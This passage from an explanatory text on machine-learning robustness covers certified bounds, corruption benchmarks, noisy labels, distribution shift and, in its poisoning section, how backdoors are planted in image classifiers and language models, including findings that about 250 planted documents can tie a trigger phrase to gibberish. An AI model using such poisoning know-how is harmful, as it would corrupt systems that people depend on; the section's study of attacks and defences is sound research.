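More noise allows larger radii but hides details that the network needs. These radii are also small for images with 150,528 colour values. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

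### Following the bounds through a network

Bound propagation gives a guarantee for the network itself, without any voting. The program starts with the lowest and highest values that each input can take within the budget, then calculates the lowest and highest possible outputs of each layer in turn. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the answer.

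The toy classifier from the last section has inputs of 1 and 0.1 and weights of 1 and 5, and the attack budget is 0.2. The first input can therefore be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, and the second anything from −0.1 to 0.3. This means the score lies between 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7. A positive score means "stop", so no attack within the budget can change the answer.

The bounds are exact here because there is only one layer. In deeper networks they become too wide, because the program treats values that move together as if they were independent. If two units both copy the first input and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero. But the program records only that each unit lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so it gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

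Training can reduce this problem. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, calculated the loss from the bounds, using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. This loss can never be lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas the loss that an attack finds can never be higher:

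$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;L_{\text{bounds}}$$

Bounds that are very loose for an ordinary network became tight after this training, because the weights adapted to them. However, the training also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so newer methods train on a weighted mixture of the attack loss and the bound loss. Training on this mixture does not guarantee robustness, so a separate program called a verifier must prove it afterwards by calculating tighter bounds and splitting difficult problems into smaller cases.

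### How close are the proofs to the attacks?

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used an adversarially trained network as a "teacher". A second network, of the same design, learned to match the teacher's probabilities even when under attack, while the bound loss kept it easy to verify. The CIFAR-10 results show the upper and lower limits for each network:

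| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The student's true robust accuracy at 8/255 must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%, so the lower bound from proof and the upper bound from attack are less than one percentage point apart. The teachers may well be more robust than the students, but nobody can prove it. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the teachers within 1,000 seconds each, and their certified accuracy of about 0% is based on those ten images.

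The student's certified accuracy was the highest for ReLU networks, the common kind whose units turn negative values into zero. SortNet, a more specialised design, has a higher certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255. That is still far below the record in attack tests, nearly 75%, set by a much larger network with no certificate. The gap may come partly from real fragility in certified networks and partly from robustness that current verifiers cannot prove.

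Progress has also depended heavily on the perturbation budget. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, carefully tuned training on interval bounds alone reaches 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255, half a point below their new method. At 2/255, the new method raises certified accuracy from 56.0% to 65.1%. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that newer methods had a much smaller advantage once the older ones had equally good training settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method for many different trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They too found less progress than earlier work had claimed, especially at larger budgets, and no method was best throughout.

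SortNet belongs to a family of networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change. If the scores can never change by more than the image does, both measured by the L2 norm, then a 1-point lead for the top class guarantees the answer within a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. This guarantee can be calculated directly from the scores, without noisy copies or a slow verifier. Such networks used to be hard to enlarge, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one to two billion weights on ImageNet. Their certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind.

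### What certificates and the law leave open

A certificate covers only the kind and size of change in its definition, so a certificate for changes of 8/255 per colour value doesn't apply to stickers, a tilted camera or fog. It also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit may have a valid certificate for that wrong answer. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by counting only correct answers, but measuring it requires labelled test images. Images the network meets in use have no labels, and a large certified radius is no evidence that the answer is right. The student network certified at 8/255 gets 46% of unaltered test images wrong. Verifiers are also software and can contain errors. Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

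Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that these duties have been postponed and will start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the lack of metrics and thresholds, which leaves developers to decide whether to run an attack or seek a certificate, what attack budget to use and what score is good enough.

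## How can a model cope with noisy inputs and faulty training data?

A road-sign classifier may receive damaged photographs in use, and its training data may contain wrong labels or examples that an attacker has planted. A developer can prepare the model for damaged photographs by training it on damaged images. Wrong labels require a training method that doesn't treat every label as correct, and planted examples require a limit on how much a few examples can influence the model.

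### Training with added noise

The simplest preparation for grainy photographs is to add noise during training. Each time the program draws a photograph, it adds a new random number to every colour value and keeps the correct label. A linear model shows why this helps. If the model's score is w·x, the loss is the squared error and the noise n has standard deviation σ, the average loss over all possible noise is

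$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[(y-w\cdot(x+n))^2\big]=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The last term grows with the squared weights, so training now favours small weights. The toy classifier multiplies a strong signal of 1 by a weight of 1 and a faint signal of 0.1 by a weight of 5, for a score of 1.5. Noise with σ = 0.2 on both inputs typically moves this score by about 1.0, and about 7% of the time it makes the score negative and the classifier misses the stop sign. Weights of 1.5 and 0 give the same score, but the same noise typically moves it by only 0.3 and almost never makes it negative.

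Goodfellow and colleagues found this training weak against deliberate attacks, but sensor grain is itself random, so here the training resembles the damage.

### ImageNet-C and its error score

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, the standard test for accidental damage. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five strengths. The corruptions are three types of noise, four types of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged developers from training on these corruptions because the test is meant to show how a network handles damage it has not seen.

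Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. For a corruption c, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where E is the share of images that a network gets wrong at strength s. Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 75%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The sums are 240 and 400, so the network scores 60%, usually written as 60. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

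ResNet-50, a later design, scored 76.7, but it also made far fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each network's error rose between clean and corrupted images, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNet designs. The newer networks were better at recognising objects in general, but they lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet did when the images were corrupted.

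### AugMix, step by step

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted networks to withstand damage that their developers had not foreseen. Their method makes varied but recognisable versions of each training image:

1. The program makes three altered copies of the image. For each copy, it picks one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing the number of colours, and applies them one after another, at random strengths where the strength can vary.
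2. It blends the three copies, pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends the result with the original image, again in random proportions.
4. It repeats these steps to make a second altered image, and the network then classifies the original and both altered versions.

Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 in the original and 100, 140 and 60 in the three copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend is 104. If the original then gets a share of 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 104, or about 110. Blending can combine many operations and keep the image close to the original, whereas applying them in a long chain soon makes it unrecognisable.

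The loss has one term for accuracy and one for consistency:

$$L(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2)$$

The p's are the network's probabilities for the three versions, and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the average KL divergence between each set of probabilities and the mean of all three. It is zero when all three sets agree. If a two-class network gives "stop" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the mean is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.11. As in TRADES, the second term favors stable answers, but AugMix uses random changes instead of searching for the worst one.

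To keep the test fair, the researchers left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, including noise, blur, brightness and contrast. They compared AugMix with several other methods on ResNet-50. One of these methods adds a type of noise not used in the test to random patches of the image.

| Training method | Error on clean images | Gaussian noise score | Motion blur score | Fog score | Mean corruption error |
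|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 79 | 84 | 75 | 80.6 |
| Noise patches | 24.5% | 67 | 81 | 75 | 74.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and restyled images | 25.2% | 61 | 63 | 63 | 64.9 |

The restyled images in the last row are training photographs repainted in the style of other pictures. They reduced errors on corrupted images but increased errors on clean ones, while AugMix alone reduced both.

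A further experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 images measured how much each part of the method contributed. With standard training, one network had an error rate of 26.9%. Applying a single random chain of operations to each image reduced this to 17.0%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 14.7%. Blending without the consistency term gave 13.1%, and the complete method gave 11.2%. The random operations alone therefore accounted for more than half of the total reduction in error.

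### Does training on one corruption help with others?

Training with noise patches helps mainly with similar corruptions, though it can help with others too. In the comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, it improved scores by 12 points for Gaussian noise, 8 for out-of-focus images and 3 for motion blur, but made no difference in fog. Earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich review found that training on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types, and that training on several could make performance slightly worse.

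Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found a sharper division between blur and noise. They fine-tuned copies of a vision transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy images. Training on noise did almost nothing for blurred images. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same. One likely reason is that blur removes fine detail while noise adds false detail, so a network can learn to handle one without getting better at the other.

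AugMix's success with unseen corruptions suggests that variety can overcome some of this. But *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study which found that augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C because their changes to images resembled its corruptions. Removing augmentations that share a name with a test corruption doesn't remove every resemblance, since blending a picture with a slightly shifted copy looks rather like motion blur. Later test sets contain different corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses two of them: ImageNet-C̄, which has 10 new corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes.

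### When the test is no longer unfamiliar

ImageNet-C has become less informative because many models are now trained on huge collections of web images, which include blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score may mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar damage or only that it has seen such damage before. Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that seldom appear online. For example, they rebuilt photographs from tiles of other pictures, or covered them with stickers, overlapping shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, their test images were about 70 from a large web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

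The test, LAION-C, has 16 broad classes, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. The best of the 58 image models, from the EVA family, reached 67.5%. GPT-4o reached 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. Nineteen people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds, averaged 47.0%, and the best reached 55.2%. The newest models tested date from 2024, so the results probably understate what today's models can do.

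The models' lead over people doesn't prove that they recognise objects in a sounder way. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the background that remains visible, which would be a shortcut. Familiarity with the distortions also matters a great deal, since fine-tuning one network on them raised its accuracy on images redrawn as bent vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. LAION-C will therefore stop measuring how models handle unfamiliar images if developers start training on it.

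Other recent work applies the ImageNet-C approach to models that combine images and text. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, visibly loses accuracy once Gaussian noise reaches the third of five strengths. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures with 49 corruptions. Qwen3-VL-30B had a mean corruption error of 62.9 on one set of questions, but this can't be compared with AugMix's 68.4 because the reference model isn't AlexNet and the task isn't classification.

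### Noise and gaps in tables

Many models read tables, such as a hospital's records of age, sex and blood pressure, and adding noise to these takes more care than adding it to photographs. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure how a trained network's error grows as they add noise to its inputs. They scale the noise to the spread of each numeric column and leave categories such as sex unchanged, because changing a category changes the meaning of the record.

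A blood test result may also be missing. Developers often fill the gap with the test's average value and add a second input that marks the result as missing. They can also blank out some known values during training so that the model learns to manage without them. However, the model can learn to rely too heavily on the marker. If doctors order a test only when they suspect a disease, a missing result is evidence that the patient is healthy, and a model that relies on this pattern will make errors at a hospital that tests everyone.

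### Why networks memorise wrong labels

A blurred photograph of a stop sign is still useful for training if its label is right, but a wrong label makes even a sharp photograph misleading. Large networks can learn wrong labels as thoroughly as right ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed this by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Standard networks learned to reproduce the random label of every training image, although those labels could not help them classify new images.

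Cross-entropy encourages this memorising. Each example pushes up the score of its label with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that label. Suppose a batch of 100 photographs contains ten wrong labels, and the network already gives a probability of 0.99 to the true class in every photograph. The 90 correctly labelled photographs then exert a combined push of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9, and the ten mislabelled ones a push of about 10, so more than 90% of the total push comes from wrong labels. A network with enough weights can reduce its loss by memorising those ten photographs one by one.

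### Losses that tolerate random mistakes

Some losses are much less sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose there are K classes, and let L_k be the loss on an image if its label were k. The useful property is that these losses always add up to the same constant C, whatever the network predicts. If a label is wrong with probability η, and every wrong class is equally likely, the average loss on an image whose true class is y is

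$$(1-\eta)L_y+\frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}L_k=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)L_y+\frac{\eta\,C}{K-1}$$

The step from left to right works because the losses for the wrong classes add up to C − L_y. The loss 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives a class, has this property. With ten classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the losses add up to C = 9.

If 40% of the labels are wrong, the factor in front of the true loss is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9, or about 0.56, and the constant is 0.4 × 9/9 = 0.4. A model with a true risk of 0.1 therefore has a risk of about 0.46 on the faulty labels, and one with a true risk of 0.3 has a risk of about 0.57. As long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong, the errors narrow the gap between the two risks but don't change their order, so the best model on faulty labels is also the best on correct ones.

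Cross-entropy has no such constant sum, because its value grows without limit as p approaches zero. With the same errors, a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 has an average cross-entropy of about 2.7. One that gives it 0.6 and divides the rest equally among the other classes has about 1.6, so training favours less confident predictions. With unlimited data, the top answer would still be right. Real training sets are finite, so the network can memorise them, which is the greater danger.

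The loss 1 − p also reduces that danger. Under this loss, an example's push is p(1 − p), so an image whose label has a probability of 0.001 has a push of about 0.001, compared with 0.999 under cross-entropy. But difficult images with correct labels get the same small push. At the start of training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, nearly every label has a probability of about 0.001, so the network learns very slowly. Developers therefore often choose a compromise between the two losses.

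### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can also leave out examples that look mislabelled. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many images before they memorise individual exceptions, so mislabelled examples usually have a high loss early in training. If a developer expects 40% of the labels to be wrong, the program can train normally for a few epochs and then update the weights using only the 60% of each batch with the lowest loss. A single network trained this way may become more confident in its own mistakes. To reduce this risk, a method called co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the low-loss examples that the other learns from.

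A correctly labelled example can also have a high loss because it is rare. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 50 with wrong labels and 20 of an unusual tram sign, and all 70 have similarly high losses. If the program drops the 50 photographs with the highest loss, it will on average lose about 14 of the 20 tram signs and keep about 14 of the 50 wrong labels.

Errors that depend on the image are harder to handle. Workers seldom mislabel images at random. They are more likely to misread a faded "80" as "60" than as "stop", and they are likely to repeat the mistake on the next faded sign. The network can then learn the mistake as a general rule. This gives the faulty labels a low loss, so a method that selects low-loss examples keeps them. The proof for constant-sum losses also fails, because it requires the factor of 0.56 to be the same for every image, and here the factor varies. A model can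 therefore lower its risk on the faulty labels by doing worse on the kinds of image that workers often mislabel.

If most faded "80" signs are labelled "60", the data alone can't show that the label is wrong. The developer needs outside information, such as a small set of photographs checked by experts. Comparing the experts' labels with the workers' labels shows how often workers confuse each pair of signs, and the training program can then allow for those rates. Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia caused the same kind of problem, because the labels differed by policy and not by chance.

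### Planted examples

An attacker can choose the errors that do the most harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on training data by their aim.

Availability poisoning makes the whole model worse. In one early example, researchers planted spam emails full of words from ordinary messages, and a spam filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail. Such damage usually shows up in standard accuracy tests.

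Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen inputs, so overall accuracy hardly changes. The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspected malware, and antivirus software then labels it. Attacks that use correctly labelled examples are hard to find by checking labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

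Backdoor poisoning makes a model give wrong outputs only when a trigger appears in the input. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Triggers can also be physical objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings one group used against face recognition. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test because the test images don't contain the trigger.

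### How many planted documents does it take?

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models, with more data, would be harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on data containing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text.

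The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured its effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text, and the poisoned models showed increases of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

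The figure of 250 applies to a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more dangerous behaviours, which earlier work found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

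Later studies have had mixed results on whether backdoors survive further training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from pretraining survived clean later training in models with up to 4 billion weights, though in one run with 2,500 planted documents the effect appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. Developers therefore can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor, though 250 planted documents may not be enough to produce one that is useful to an attacker in a finished product.

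### Filtering the data

The most direct defence is to find the planted examples and remove them. Vassilev and colleagues describe several filters, including one that discards any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added to the training set. Others look for outliers, or for clusters of examples that the network represents unusually. The accuracy filter works well against availability attacks but can miss a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Filters generally work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, because a few well-hidden examples barely stand out.

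A filter may have to catch nearly all the planted documents to protect a language model. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 250 planted documents worked but attacks with 100 did not, so a filter that caught 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100. Anthropic points out that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the defender can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards.

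Some defences examine the model for a trigger by searching for a small pattern that pushes almost any image into one class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Early versions assumed that the trigger always appeared in the same place, but attackers have since made triggers that move around the image or spread across all of it.

### A guarantee from separate models

Voting can limit the effect of planted examples without finding any of them. The developer divides the training data into many parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the most common answer. A rule based only on an example's own content decides which part it joins, so adding one example doesn't move any others. Each planted example can then affect only one model. If n₁ models vote for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe against r planted examples whenever

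$$r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

The gap is divided by two because a corrupted model can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With 620 votes for "stop" and 300 for "give way", no set of 159 planted examples can change the answer. If the attacker can replace existing examples, each replacement may affect two models, one that loses an example and one that gains one, which roughly halves the limit. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed random seeds, because otherwise chance could change votes too.

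This guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, as a certificate from randomised smoothing does. Obtaining it also greatly reduces accuracy. Dividing CIFAR-10 into 1,000 parts leaves each model with only 50 photographs from which to learn ten classes. An ensemble of language models would need a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 planted documents, so it would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

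## How can a model keep working when its surroundings change?

A model trained on clean, correctly labeled photographs can still do poorly in a new place. If nearly all the cows in the training data stand on grass, a classifier will rely on grass to recognize cows. A developer who knows which combinations of animal and background are rare can give them more weight in training. Otherwise, the developer can look for patterns that hold in several places, generate images of the missing conditions, or collect far more varied data.

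### Training for the worst-off group

A low average error can hide a bad result in some settings. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model that has an error of 0.3 in every setting with one that has no error in half the settings and an error of 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25. But the first is safer for anyone who doesn't know where the model will be used.

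Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

$$R_{\text{group}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of examples in group g. The formula resembles the robust risk used against attackers, except that the maximum is over groups of examples instead of changes to an image. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

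To test it, they built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. The background therefore matches the bird in 95% of the images, as in the cow and camel example.

The training program keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. It takes an example from one group, raises that group's weight according to the loss, rescales all the weights, and then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight:

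$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q L(\theta,x,y)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)$$

The two η's set the step sizes. Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25 and η_q is 0.1. A loss of 2.0 on a waterbird on land would raise that group's weight to about 0.29, while a loss of 0.1 on a landbird on land would raise its group's weight only to 0.252. If waterbirds on land kept a loss of 2.0 and the other groups a loss of 0.1, ten updates per group would bring the weight of waterbirds on land to about 0.69. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time.

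At first group DRO worked poorly, because the networks memorised their training images. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, the method has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits used here to test recognition of blond hair, ordinary training and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on blond men, the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or by penalising large weights much more than usual. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training fell to 21.3% on the same measure, because a network that can't fit every example gets the rare cases wrong first. They also added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size, because memorising reduces accuracy most on small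 groups. With C = 2, this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. The adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, they compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simpler method that samples every group equally often:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
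|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points but raised accuracy on the worst group by almost 28 points. Sampling the groups equally produced most of that gain, but it failed on MultiNLI, where groups of the same size are not equally hard to learn.

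The developer has to know the shortcut in advance and label every training example by group. Rough labels still help. When the researchers grouped the CelebA portraits by lipstick instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. But the method protects only against new mixtures of the groups it was given, which would not include a penguin on ice.

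### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest may still have learned what a waterbird looks like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every background matched its bird. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual test was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, about as good as a network trained on balanced data.

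A network's last layer multiplies the features from the earlier layers by weights and adds them up to score each class. If the earlier layers already detect both beaks and forests, the errors may come from those weights. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. They trained this layer separately on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights.

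On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%. It also did slightly better than group DRO on a set of online comments (70.1% against 69.9%), but worse on CelebA (88.3% against 88.9%) and MultiNLI (74.7% against 77.7%). Once the features have been computed, retraining takes only minutes on one graphics card, even with 1.2 million images, and only the small balanced set needs group labels.

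The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned. The researchers also made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always predicted the label, the network learned much less about the vehicles, and a new last layer could not correct this. The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds.

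### Patterns that hold in every training environment

Both methods need someone to identify the shortcut. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to find it from the data. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies between countries, while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Pooling and shuffling the photographs hides this difference, so IRM keeps each source, or "environment", separate.

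The idea comes from research on causation. Suppose a quantity X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. In one of the paper's examples, the best rule for predicting Y from both gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A rule that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. This rule is less accurate during training, but it is the only one of the three that still works when something disturbs X₂.

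IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. The practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2_{w=1}\Big]$$

Here R^e is the risk in environment e, Φ is the model, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient shows whether scaling the model's scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, which suggests that it relies on something that varies between environments.

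The researchers tested this on coloured digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. Over the two training environments a colour rule is right 85% of the time, so it gives its answers a probability of 0.85. This is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, and its penalty, the sum of the two squared gradients, is about 0.015. The shape rule gives 0.75 in both environments, which matches its accuracy, so its penalty is zero. Before the penalty, the colour rule's total loss is lower by about 0.28, so the shape rule has the lower total with the penalty included once λ exceeds about 19.

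Ordinary training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. A network given the digits in grey reached 73.0% in the test, so the IRM network had learned to mostly ignore colour.

### The DomainBed comparison

Researchers proposed many other methods for domain generalisation, which means learning from several sources and then working on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that inconsistent tests had exaggerated the progress. They used one procedure, called DomainBed, to compare eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image collections. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects, and another contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. They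 held back one source at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden sources. The best special method, CORAL, which makes the features of different sources statistically alike, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on all four collections where the researchers compared them. The researchers credited a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, which earlier studies had often not given to ordinary training.

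The results depended heavily on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. When they kept the model that did best on held-out images from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, because a model can do well on those images by relying on colour. When they chose settings using images from the hidden source, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. These scores are averages over different choices of hidden source, so they aren't comparable with the 66.9% above. IRM can therefore find the better rule, but a developer who has no data from the new source may be unable to tell whether it has.

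Group DRO's poor results in DomainBed are consistent with its Waterbirds results because the groups were defined differently. In DomainBed, each group was a whole source, such as all the cartoons. On Waterbirds, each group combined a type of bird with a background, so the examples where the shortcut fails had their own groups.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, wondered whether a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognise cartoons, and whether better tests would reveal differences between the methods. Later methods scored higher, and *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits two of them, SWAD and MIRO, with the best results on the benchmark. But *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++, an even better-tuned version of ordinary training that overtook the recent special methods.

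That paper also proves that ordinary training on pooled data falls short when the correct answer for the same input differs between sources. Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia is one example. A model can apply the right definition only if it takes into account which hospital an X-ray came from, so the remedy here is the opposite of invariance.

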